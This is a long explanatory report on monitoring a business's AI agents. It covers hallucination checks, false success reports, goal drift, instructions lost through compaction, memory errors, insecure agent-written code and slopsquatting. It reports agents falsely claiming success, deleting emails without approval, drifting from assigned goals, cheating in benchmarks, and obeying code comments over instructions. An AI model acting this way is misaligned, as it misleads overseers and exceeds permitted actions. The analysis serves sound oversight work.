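*ToolHACE* (2026) labels four kinds of error found by comparing an agent's answer with a tool's output. The answer can contradict the output, for instance by giving 2023 where the tool returned 2022. It can add facts that aren't in the output, or add unsupported commentary. It can also leave out information. If the agent quotes the right price but omits a minimum order of 500 bearings, the answer misleads the buyer, but it would pass a checker that only looks for support for each sentence.

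The comparison can't detect an out-of-date list. It also does little for the salt-water answer, which has no source to compare it with. At best the checker can flag that answer as unsupported, and a strict checker will also flag true statements from the model's memory. The manufacturer can measure the checker's recall and precision on its own price lists by planting known errors in a sample of answers.

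Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit suggests that firms can buy protection against false output off the shelf. Its diagram of security layers puts Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard, which filter a model's input and output, in a layer that "catches hallucinations, toxic content". Whether these filters catch hallucinations depends on what they are built to classify.

The content filter that Microsoft describes for its AI platform checks text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades the severity of each from safe to high. None of these categories covers factual accuracy, so the filter would probably rate a wrong bearing price as safe.

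However, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists a separate feature called groundedness detection, which looks for hallucinated or unsupported material. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, the version previewed in March 2024 compares a response with source materials provided by the user. The diagram is therefore right about part of the product. A firm that turns on only the harm filter gets no check on hallucinations, and one that turns on groundedness detection also has to supply the price list. A buyer of Llama Guard or any other filter can ask whether it receives the source along with the answer, because without the source it can't check the answer against the listed price of €4.70.

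### Asking the same question several times

When there is no source to check an answer against, a program can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. A model that is guessing will often guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Ten answers that all mean "€4.70" give an entropy of 0. Five for €4.70 and five for €4.10 give 1 bit, and three different birthdays in three attempts give about 1.6 bits. The program raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold raises recall but reduces precision.

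The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the training text contains a common misconception about bearings and salt water, ten samples may agree on it. Even when the answers differ, they may all be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although the word has only one. The disagreement would correctly indicate a problem, but the most common answer would still be wrong.

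Generating several samples also takes several times as much compute as generating one. For an agent, the program can compare proposed tool calls before running any of them, which might expose an invented supplier number if the number differs between samples. It shouldn't run every call to compare the results, because that could place the same order several times.

### How well model judges do

A judge model can read an agent's whole transcript, so it could in principle find any of the four errors. Measurements so far are discouraging, especially for false reports.

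Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of agents in simulated customer service. A program had checked the runs by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those. Advani then tested whether five judge models could distinguish these false successes from real ones. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64, which means it had a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%.

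The judges tended to believe an agent that sounded confident. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, did better when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving it the exact task requirements didn't improve on that. Even with the requirements, the judges still had to work out from the transcript what had happened.

A much simpler program, a classifier that Advani trained on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, did better. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. When it flagged 10% of the runs for a person to review, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge, flagging the same share, found 13% of the false successes, and 58% of its flags were correct.

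Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same reviewing effort. The published recall and precision figures don't support that ratio, because they imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of all runs can find at most about 22% of the false successes. If the proportion had been 7%, as in the classifier's test, the judge's precision would probably have been closer to 10%. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, and by that measure the classifier is still clearly better.

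A serious weakness of the classifier is that it learns the vocabulary of one business. When it was trained on airline cases and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. The manufacturer would therefore need perhaps 50 to 100 labelled examples each of real and false success from its own orders.

The judges in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5, could tell if an agent's answer contained a hallucination, using 693 transcripts from seven kinds of agent. GPT-5 did best, with 73.2% recall and a 70.2% F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Both figures average the results for hallucinated and clean transcripts, so guessing scores about 50%.

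Finding the step that caused the error was harder. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified it in 41.1% of cases. For errors in tool use, which include wrong arguments, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. The human annotators' initial agreement on the step was 77.9%. Liu and colleagues kept only transcripts on which four judge models had disagreed, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary work. Three models scored about 18% higher on older sets of single answers than on these transcripts, which suggests that a judge does better with one answer and its source than with a long transcript.

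A judge is more useful when it has less to work out. In the file-review study, Smyth and colleagues used a program to establish which files the agent had opened. They then gave that list and the agent's report to Claude Opus 4.8, which only had to decide whether the report was honest about any gaps.

### Checking what actually happened

The most reliable way to check an agent's claim that "the order was sent" is to look for the order in the company's database and the mail server's records. The checking program should take the expected part, quantity and price from the buyer's own message. If it took them from the agent's summary, it would miss any misreading that appeared in both the summary and the order.

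The benchmarks use this kind of check as their answer key, so they don't report its recall or precision separately. In live use, the check gives wrong results when it has an incomplete description of the right outcome or looks in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. An agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the results, but the page still requested only 100. A check of the new setting would have passed, so finding the problem required checking the page.

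A website's success message is also weaker evidence that an action worked than a check of the result. In one altered web task in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop and received a forged success response. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status, which would have shown that there was no return.

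Independent checks may make false reports less common. In Advani's telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could see whether a fix had worked, false reports of success made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% for airline tasks. The 3% represents 15 cases in a single line of business, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

Some work leaves no database record to check. If an agent says it compared all twelve suppliers' price lists, the only evidence is the log of its tool calls. If the log has no call for one of the lists, the report is false. Even if every call is there, the agent may have misread a list it opened.

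It can also be unclear at first whether an action succeeded. If the connection to the supplier drops just after the agent submits an order, the agent gets an error even though the supplier may have accepted the order. Sending it again could buy the bearings twice, so the program should first check the supplier's system for the order. A message in the sent folder doesn't prove that anyone at the supplier has received it.

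The agent needs the maker's data sheet to check whether the bearing can run in salt water, because the company's own records won't show it. If the sheet doesn't cover salt water, someone has to ask the maker before the order goes out.

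## Changes in an agent's behaviour over time

Drift is a change over time in an agent's behaviour or error rate that its operator didn't choose, whereas a hallucination is a single error. If the purchasing agent has always misquoted 2% of prices, it hallucinates but hasn't drifted; it has drifted if that rate climbs to 5% over the summer. No single wrong quote would reveal the change, so the manufacturer has to compare many tasks from one period with many from another to notice it.

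Drift can be a correct response to new circumstances. Suppose the firm's main supplier of bearings raises its prices and the agent moves most of its orders to a competitor. The agent's behaviour has changed sharply without anyone deciding to change it, but the agent is still doing what the firm asked. A monitor can report the shift, but someone who knows about the price rise has to recognize that it was correct.

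### Changes to the model and to the work

Most firms rent their model from a provider, which can retrain it, compress it to save money or edit the instructions added to every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in live services. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers counted a change only when one day's readings differed from the previous day's by far more than usual.

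The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but those had only 6.9 years of observation in total, so a true rate as high as 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could have produced none by chance. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't measure whether the answers got worse. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Nebius declined to give details but said it makes changes regularly.

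Even when a change is confirmed, it can be hard to tell whether it is an improvement. After an update, the purchasing agent might tell buyers more often that it can't confirm a price. It would then answer fewer questions but also give fewer wrong answers. Whether that is better depends on how much a wrong price costs the firm.

The agent's inputs can also change while the model stays the same. If a supplier switches from quoting per bearing to quoting per box of ten, an agent that still reads each quote as being for one bearing will give wrong prices.

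An agent's success rate can fall because its mix of work changes, even if it gets no worse at any type of task. Suppose it succeeds on 98% of price questions and 80% of technical ones. If technical questions rise from 10% to 30% of the work, overall success falls from 96.2% to 92.6%. The firm can detect this by tracking the success rate for each type of question separately.

### Experiments on goal drift

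An agent may also stop pursuing its original goal during a long run. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a portfolio for a fictional fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, set a goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news stories and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but never an order to switch. Each stock suited only one goal, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its original goal without these messages, and 60% with them, had a drift score of 0.2.

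The researchers tested four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each simulation. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a few sentences to the prompt telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal removed most of the drift.

Those sentences weren't enough in a harder test, in which agents temporarily pursued the opposite goal and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with 64 such steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

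To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. There was much less drift, so length alone doesn't explain it. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

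On the original test, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model they tried except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. A manufacturer would create a similar situation if it replaced the agent's model halfway through a negotiation and gave the new model the old one's history.

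It is sometimes unclear whether an agent should have kept to its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to make a payment service faster by relying on an earlier login check for sensitive operations. Comments in the code urged the agents to check again each time. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking its instruction in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed theirs. Many security engineers would prefer what GPT-5 mini did, but anyone able to add comments to the code could use the same weakness to override a legitimate instruction.

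### Long runs and lost instructions

A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Most agent programs then use compaction, which replaces the full history with a summary written by a model. The agent can lose any instruction that the summary leaves out.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which replaced its earlier context with a summary. After compaction and a message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's condition. Repeating the condition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

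In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in longer runs. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

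Despite this, changing how often compaction happened had little effect on the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents' files stayed on disk, so the agents could recover their progress but not the missing rules. A firm that checks only the finished work could therefore miss the loss of those rules. This loss doesn't explain why agents began to cheat in these runs, though, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

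Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries dropped 19% of the users' instructions. They dropped 6% of instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If the same pattern holds in purchasing, a summary is more likely to keep "order 500 bearings" than "don't contact the old supplier".

Agents can also keep their goal and still fail. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including GPT-6 Astra, build video games in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, but the best of the four scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), 72% of GPT-5.4's failures came after partial progress, when the agent left every path to a solution and couldn't get back.

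### Mistakes that accumulate in memory

Some agents store notes between tasks, such as lessons about what worked. A wrong lesson can cause errors in later tasks, and the agent may then draw the same wrong lesson from those tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept their lessons with agents that kept only records of past tasks and worked out new lessons when needed. The agents that kept only records did better in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, their success rate was 96.0%, compared with 92.7% for agents that kept lessons, when both used Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 54.7% compared with 26.7% when both used Llama 4 Scout.

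The title somewhat overstates the case against memory. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that retrieved stored lessons succeeded on an average of 49% of tasks, compared with about 41% for a basic agent with no stored experience.

A note can also become wrong after the agent stores it. For example, "Supplier B is cheapest for bearings" may be true in March and false in June. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which a memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts reversed. Removing contradicted entries kept accuracy steady.

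The same paper reports that notes lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a buyer might let the agent order without approval for one week. If the note leaves out the one-week limit, the agent will treat the permission as permanent.

Researchers have systematically measured only one of these causes in live services, changes by providers, and they haven't measured how those changes affect customers' tasks. The real coding sessions show that summaries lose instructions in practice, but not how often agents then break them. The evidence on goal drift, faulty memory and reversed facts comes mainly from tests. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions a production agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse after its memory was condensed, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. The manufacturer therefore has to measure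 how its own agent changes over time.

### Fixed versions and repeated test tasks

A firm can prevent some drift by choosing an endpoint that the provider ties to a fixed model version. This doesn't prevent drift caused by new inputs, long runs or faulty memory, and the firm still has to trust the provider not to change the version. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking one endpoint every hour with their method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

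The firm can also freeze the agent's memory. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) cites a study in which an agent that kept updating its memory became less accurate than one without memory, while the same agent's accuracy held steady when its memory was frozen. A frozen memory won't include new prices and suppliers.

Repeating the same test tasks shows whether a change affects the agent's work. The manufacturer could collect several hundred questions and orders with known correct answers, run them every week on a copy of its database and compare the scores. Because the tasks stay the same, a lower score suggests a change in the model, its instructions or its memory. Running the tasks again with an empty memory helps show whether memory is the cause. If the score stays the same while results in real use get worse, the inputs have probably changed.

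Some of the test tasks should be long enough to trigger compaction and include a rule that the agent could break. Otherwise, the tests will not detect instructions lost during compaction.

Test tasks can't cover work that nobody foresaw, so a person should also review a random sample of real tasks. Complaints can't replace this review, because buyers may not notice a wrong price. A model judge could read every task, but it misses many cases where an agent falsely reports success, and the judge's own model version can change.

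### How many tasks a firm has to review

Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 92%. The number of tasks that the firm has to review in each period to detect this is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the comparison will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the firm will miss a real fall of this size one time in five. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small falls requires very large samples.

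A firm whose agent does 50 tasks a day would have to review every task for 21 days before the change and 21 days after it. By then, the agent would have failed on about 32 more tasks than at the old rate. At five minutes per review, each period would take 88 hours. Reviewing only ten tasks a day would lengthen each period to 105 days.

Large falls are much easier to detect. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% requires only about 137 reviews in each period, or less than three days' work by the agent.

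Running the same test tasks in both periods can reveal a small fall with a smaller sample. If 4% of the tasks go from passing to failing and 1% go the other way, about 430 tasks are enough to detect the same three-point fall. This advantage disappears if success on each task is purely random. A program can also grade most of the tasks, so the firm doesn't need a reviewer for every run.

### A running total of failures

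The formula assumes a single planned comparison. A firm that repeats the comparison every morning will eventually get a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, is better suited to continuous checking. After each reviewed task, it updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here, x_t is 1 if task t failed and 0 if it succeeded. The constant k lies between the normal failure rate and the rate the firm wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

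For failure rates of 5% and 8%, the firm could set k to 0.0625. Each failure then adds 0.9375 to the total, and each success subtracts 0.0625 unless the total is already at zero. Starting from zero, a failure raises the total to 0.9375, five successes lower it to 0.625, and another failure raises it to 1.5625. The total tends to fall back to zero at a 5% failure rate and to rise at 8%.

With h = 5, the chart detects the higher rate after about 210 reviewed tasks on average, but it raises a false alarm about every 1,450 tasks when nothing has changed. If the firm reviews all 50 tasks a day, it detects the change in about four days and gets a false alarm about once a month. With h = 10, detection takes about 490 tasks, or ten days, and false alarms come more than a year apart. A firm that reviews ten tasks a day would take about 49 days to detect the change with h = 10.

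The chart still needs an accurate baseline. If the baseline failure rate is set at 5% but the true normal rate is 6%, false alarms will be much more frequent. Even after 1,000 reviews, an estimate near 5% is accurate only to within about 1.4 percentage points.

### Why similar text is a poor guide

Because reviewing is expensive, a firm might prefer software that compares the wording of new answers with old ones. But "The bearing costs €4.70" and "The bearing costs €4.10" differ by one character, while a longer, more polite answer with the right price may share few words with the original. A measure of textual similarity could flag the polite answer and pass the wrong price. (Software that looks for unusual network traffic has a similar problem, since unusual isn't the same as harmful.)

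*You've Changed* (2025) uses statistical tests on generated text to detect changes to a model. It acknowledges that knowing only that a model has changed may be of limited use, and that the method can't identify why an application's behaviour changed. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* found that similarity between an agent's stored notes doesn't predict memory failure, contrary to one theory that memory fails as its entries become more alike.

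A change in wording is easy to notice and is still a reason to run the test tasks early. If the agent gets the prices and orders right, the manufacturer can ignore the new wording.

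## How often agents write vulnerable code

The purchasing agent's sandbox contains the price-import script only while the agent writes and tests it. If the manufacturer accepts the script, a programmer merges it into the code that the company's own servers run. Any flaw in the script is then a flaw in the company's system, which runs outside the sandbox on another machine.

The servers can have their own limits, but not very tight ones, because a price import has to be able to change prices, which is also what an attacker would most like to do.

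### Working code and secure code

The script works if it stores the right prices from an ordinary price list, and it is secure if an attacker can't use a malicious price list to make it do anything else.

Suppose the script builds each database command by pasting the supplier's description of a part between two quotation marks. A description like "ball bearing, 20 mm" causes no trouble, but a supplier could send one that contains a quotation mark followed by a command to set every price to zero. The extra mark ends the description early, and the database runs the rest as a command. This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. The usual repair is to send the description to the database separately from the command. Ordinary price lists give the same result before and after the repair, so a test that uses only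 those lists can't reveal the flaw.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe a similar importer that an agent really wrote. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that loads settings from an uploaded archive of YAML files, a text format for structured data. It ran 33 checks of its own, fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests. But it read the files with the YAML library's default parser, which lets a file create almost any kind of object on the server. When the researchers uploaded four hostile archives, three wrote files to the server and the fourth made it contact an outside address. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe parser and passed the same functional tests.

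### The LSCBench results

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, contains 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records, and security experts adapted the other 35 from Java code at their own companies. For each vulnerability, the researchers asked an agent to write removed code again in three separate tasks, which covered the affected functions, the affected files, and a larger part of the project (or all of it, if it was small). The resulting 450 tasks span seven programming languages and 24 CWE types. The instructions describe what the code must do and never mention security.

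Each agent had one attempt at each task, with no network access. A separate program then ran functional tests and security tests that the agent had never seen. The security tests replayed a known attack on the running software. The researchers first checked that the original vulnerable code failed these tests and the repaired code passed them. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs. If that version passed a security test, the test was only matching text, and the researchers dropped the task.

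| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with a security reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 410 tasks, and 297 of those solutions (72%) failed the security tests. A firm that relied only on functional tests would have merged all 297. Functional scores are also a poor guide to choosing an agent, since Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score but the lowest score for code that was both functional and secure. The agents didn't all fail on the same tasks, and for 44.0% of tasks at least one of the six produced a secure solution.

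The reminder was one sentence asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". It raised the joint score by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four agents that received it, and their functional scores barely changed. Those agents evidently had security knowledge that they didn't use unless asked. The manufacturer should include such a sentence in every coding request, since adding it takes almost no effort. Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on more than half of the tasks.

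### Which weaknesses agents avoid

Without the reminder, results varied widely by type of weakness. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both functional and secure. These tasks involve flaws such as reading past the end of a block of memory. The rate was 19.4% for SQL injection, the flaw in the price-import example. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker couldn't reach directly, and 0.7% for information exposure.

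Wu and colleagues attribute this to whether a programmer can tell from the code what defence is needed. A programmer can often prevent a memory error by checking a length before using it, and the need for that check is visible in the code. To prevent request forgery, the programmer has to know which addresses the server should refuse, which the code may not indicate.

One task came from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a company's own computers. Users could give it an address to fetch a model's settings from, including an address on the server's own disk. The official fix allows only files inside the models folder. None of the six agents added that restriction, so a user could read the server's private files.

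The instructions for the LocalAI task didn't specify which files were off limits, and the agents had nobody to ask, so the near-zero scores partly measure missing information rather than carelessness. The scores also come from few cases, with 3 successes in 126 attempts for request forgery and 1 in 144 for information exposure. But a buyer who asks for an import script will probably leave out the same information, and the general reminder barely helped with these two weaknesses. The manufacturer would do better to specify which addresses the script may contact and which data it may return.

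### Why these aren't rates for ordinary code

Every LSCBench task comes from a place where a programmer once created a vulnerability, and most code gives no opportunity to create one. The researchers also chose the hardest public cases in each language, ranked by the size of the repair and of the project, and then gave priority to severe types of weakness. The scores therefore show how often agents avoid vulnerabilities in these selected cases and don't measure how much of their everyday code is secure.

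If 2% of the manufacturer's coding tasks contained such a trap, and 72% of the agent's working programs for those tasks had the resulting flaw, about 1.4% of all its working programs would have a flaw of this kind. The 2% is invented, and the true share will differ between firms.

The benchmark also can't show that agents are worse than people at avoiding vulnerabilities, because it was built from 150 vulnerabilities that the original programmers had failed to avoid.

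The benchmark makes agents look better in some ways and worse in others than they would in the manufacturer's own code. Its security tests check for one known flaw, so a solution that passes may contain others. But experts who examined 20 failures from each agent found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the flaw, apparently from memory. This is less likely with private code that was never in a model's training data.

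### Flaws copied from surrounding code

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on LSCBench when it had more code to write, producing functional and secure code for 20.0% of the smallest tasks and 30.7% of the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a small gap, the surrounding code leads it back to the original, vulnerable design.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the influence of surrounding code directly in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They gave agents the same task in versions of a project that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in it.

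In 96 tasks, agents had to write a new web service in a folder that was empty or held up to five finished services, none of which the new service depended on. Insecure existing services reduced the share of new services that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty folder, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from established C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code from a place where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. In one version of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary check, and in the other it didn't. With the secure version, 91 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 attempts built and withstood the known attack, compared with only 42 with the insecure version. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five agents,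 including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and was never below 25.

The 35.4 points are the difference between two success rates, not the share of code that was insecure. This difference combines the benefit of good examples with the harm of bad ones, because an agent can't do these tasks without the surrounding project and there was no neutral version to compare with. The comparable figure for the web services is therefore 7.8 points, not 3.4. Sun and colleagues suggest the C and C++ gap is larger because those tasks require the agent to read and use the surrounding code.

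Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the researchers picked projects that already contained similar code. They also didn't test whether the new C and C++ code worked as intended, only whether the project built and withstood the attack. This could inflate the success rates, but it affects both versions of a task, so it probably has less effect on the gap between their success rates.

Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. The manufacturer should repair any old import script that pastes suppliers' text into database commands before asking the agent to write another in the same style.

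### Flaws that agents recognize when asked

Sun and colleagues also tested whether three of the agents could find the known flaw in C and C++ code they had just written, asking only whether the code had any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, with GPT-6 Astra the best at 75.8%. Agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

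This makes it worthwhile to request a review after each coding task. However, the 69.9% figure is recall, and the study didn't measure precision because the researchers put the question only to agents that had written vulnerable code.

When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. Models can be wrong about why they produced an output, but this explanation is consistent with the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result.

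### Agents' code in real projects

Agents look better in studies of everyday work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five agents and from human programmers. Kraishan searched the added lines in 8,933 of them for patterns that suggest a security flaw, such as a password written into the code. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but that is based on only 241 pull requests, and its changes were typically much larger than those of the other groups.

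Kraishan also followed merged changes for 90 days. Projects reversed 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from the agent Devin. Projects reverse changes for many reasons besides security, and people may give agents easier tasks. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from older versions of these agents.

These results are compatible with LSCBench's. Most everyday changes contain no trap, and a search for suspicious text can't easily find a missing check. Kraishan searched for eight types of weakness, but not request forgery or information exposure, the two that agents handled worst on LSCBench.

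In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) used a more thorough tool on older code. They collected 7,703 files from February 2024 whose comments credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, and scanned them with CodeQL, a program that examines code without running it. CodeQL found no security weakness in 87.9% of the files, though a clean scan doesn't prove that code is secure.

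Human review doesn't reliably remove the flaws that remain. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found that projects merged many flawed ones. When projects rejected one, the reason was often inactivity or missing tests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' "silent" pull requests, which attract no discussion. Of these, 98.53% left the project's total number of vulnerabilities unchanged, though this would include any that removed one flaw and added another. Adding or removing vulnerabilities made no difference to a pull request's chance of acceptance.

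Some of these flaws reach users. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces 78 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to AI-written code, from 46,831 security advisories between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. It rates 43 of them critical or high in severity. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

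Developers may be using agents more, so the rise doesn't show that agents are writing worse code. The total is probably too low because AI-written code often carries no label. The lab also warns that its list may contain errors. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how much code agents wrote in the same period.

### Invented package names

An agent can also make code insecure by naming a package that doesn't exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If the price-import script needs to read spreadsheets, the agent will probably install a package for that and may make up a plausible name for the package.

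Installing a package whose name a model invented normally fails. But in an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker puts many coding questions to popular models, collects the package names they invent and registers a malicious package under one of them. When a model later suggests that name to someone else, the installation succeeds and can run the attacker's code. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160.

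The agent's sandbox can limit what the package does during development, but it won't normally block the download, because the registry has to be on the egress allowlist for any package to install. Once the manufacturer merges the script, its own servers will install the package too.

Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. In earlier tests by Spracklen and colleagues, invented packages averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

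All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several providers. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names. Churilov tested models that answered from memory, so an agent that can search a registry may invent fewer.

Attackers don't yet seem to be widely exploiting the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov followed for about six months, 25 became real packages, and one of those is known to have contained malware. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of such names get registered, about 3 answers in 10,000 would include the name of a package that someone later registered, and many of those packages may be harmless. The risk would be higher if attackers concentrated on the names that models repeat most often. The models also suggested at least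 23 names that had previously been used for malware that the registries had since removed.

Before the agent installs a package, a program can look up its name in the registry, and the policy engine blocks the command if the name isn't registered. The check should use the name in the install command, because the name in the code can differ. For example, Python code imports the package PyYAML as "yaml". Churilov had to correct his earlier results because he had counted some valid names as invented for this reason.

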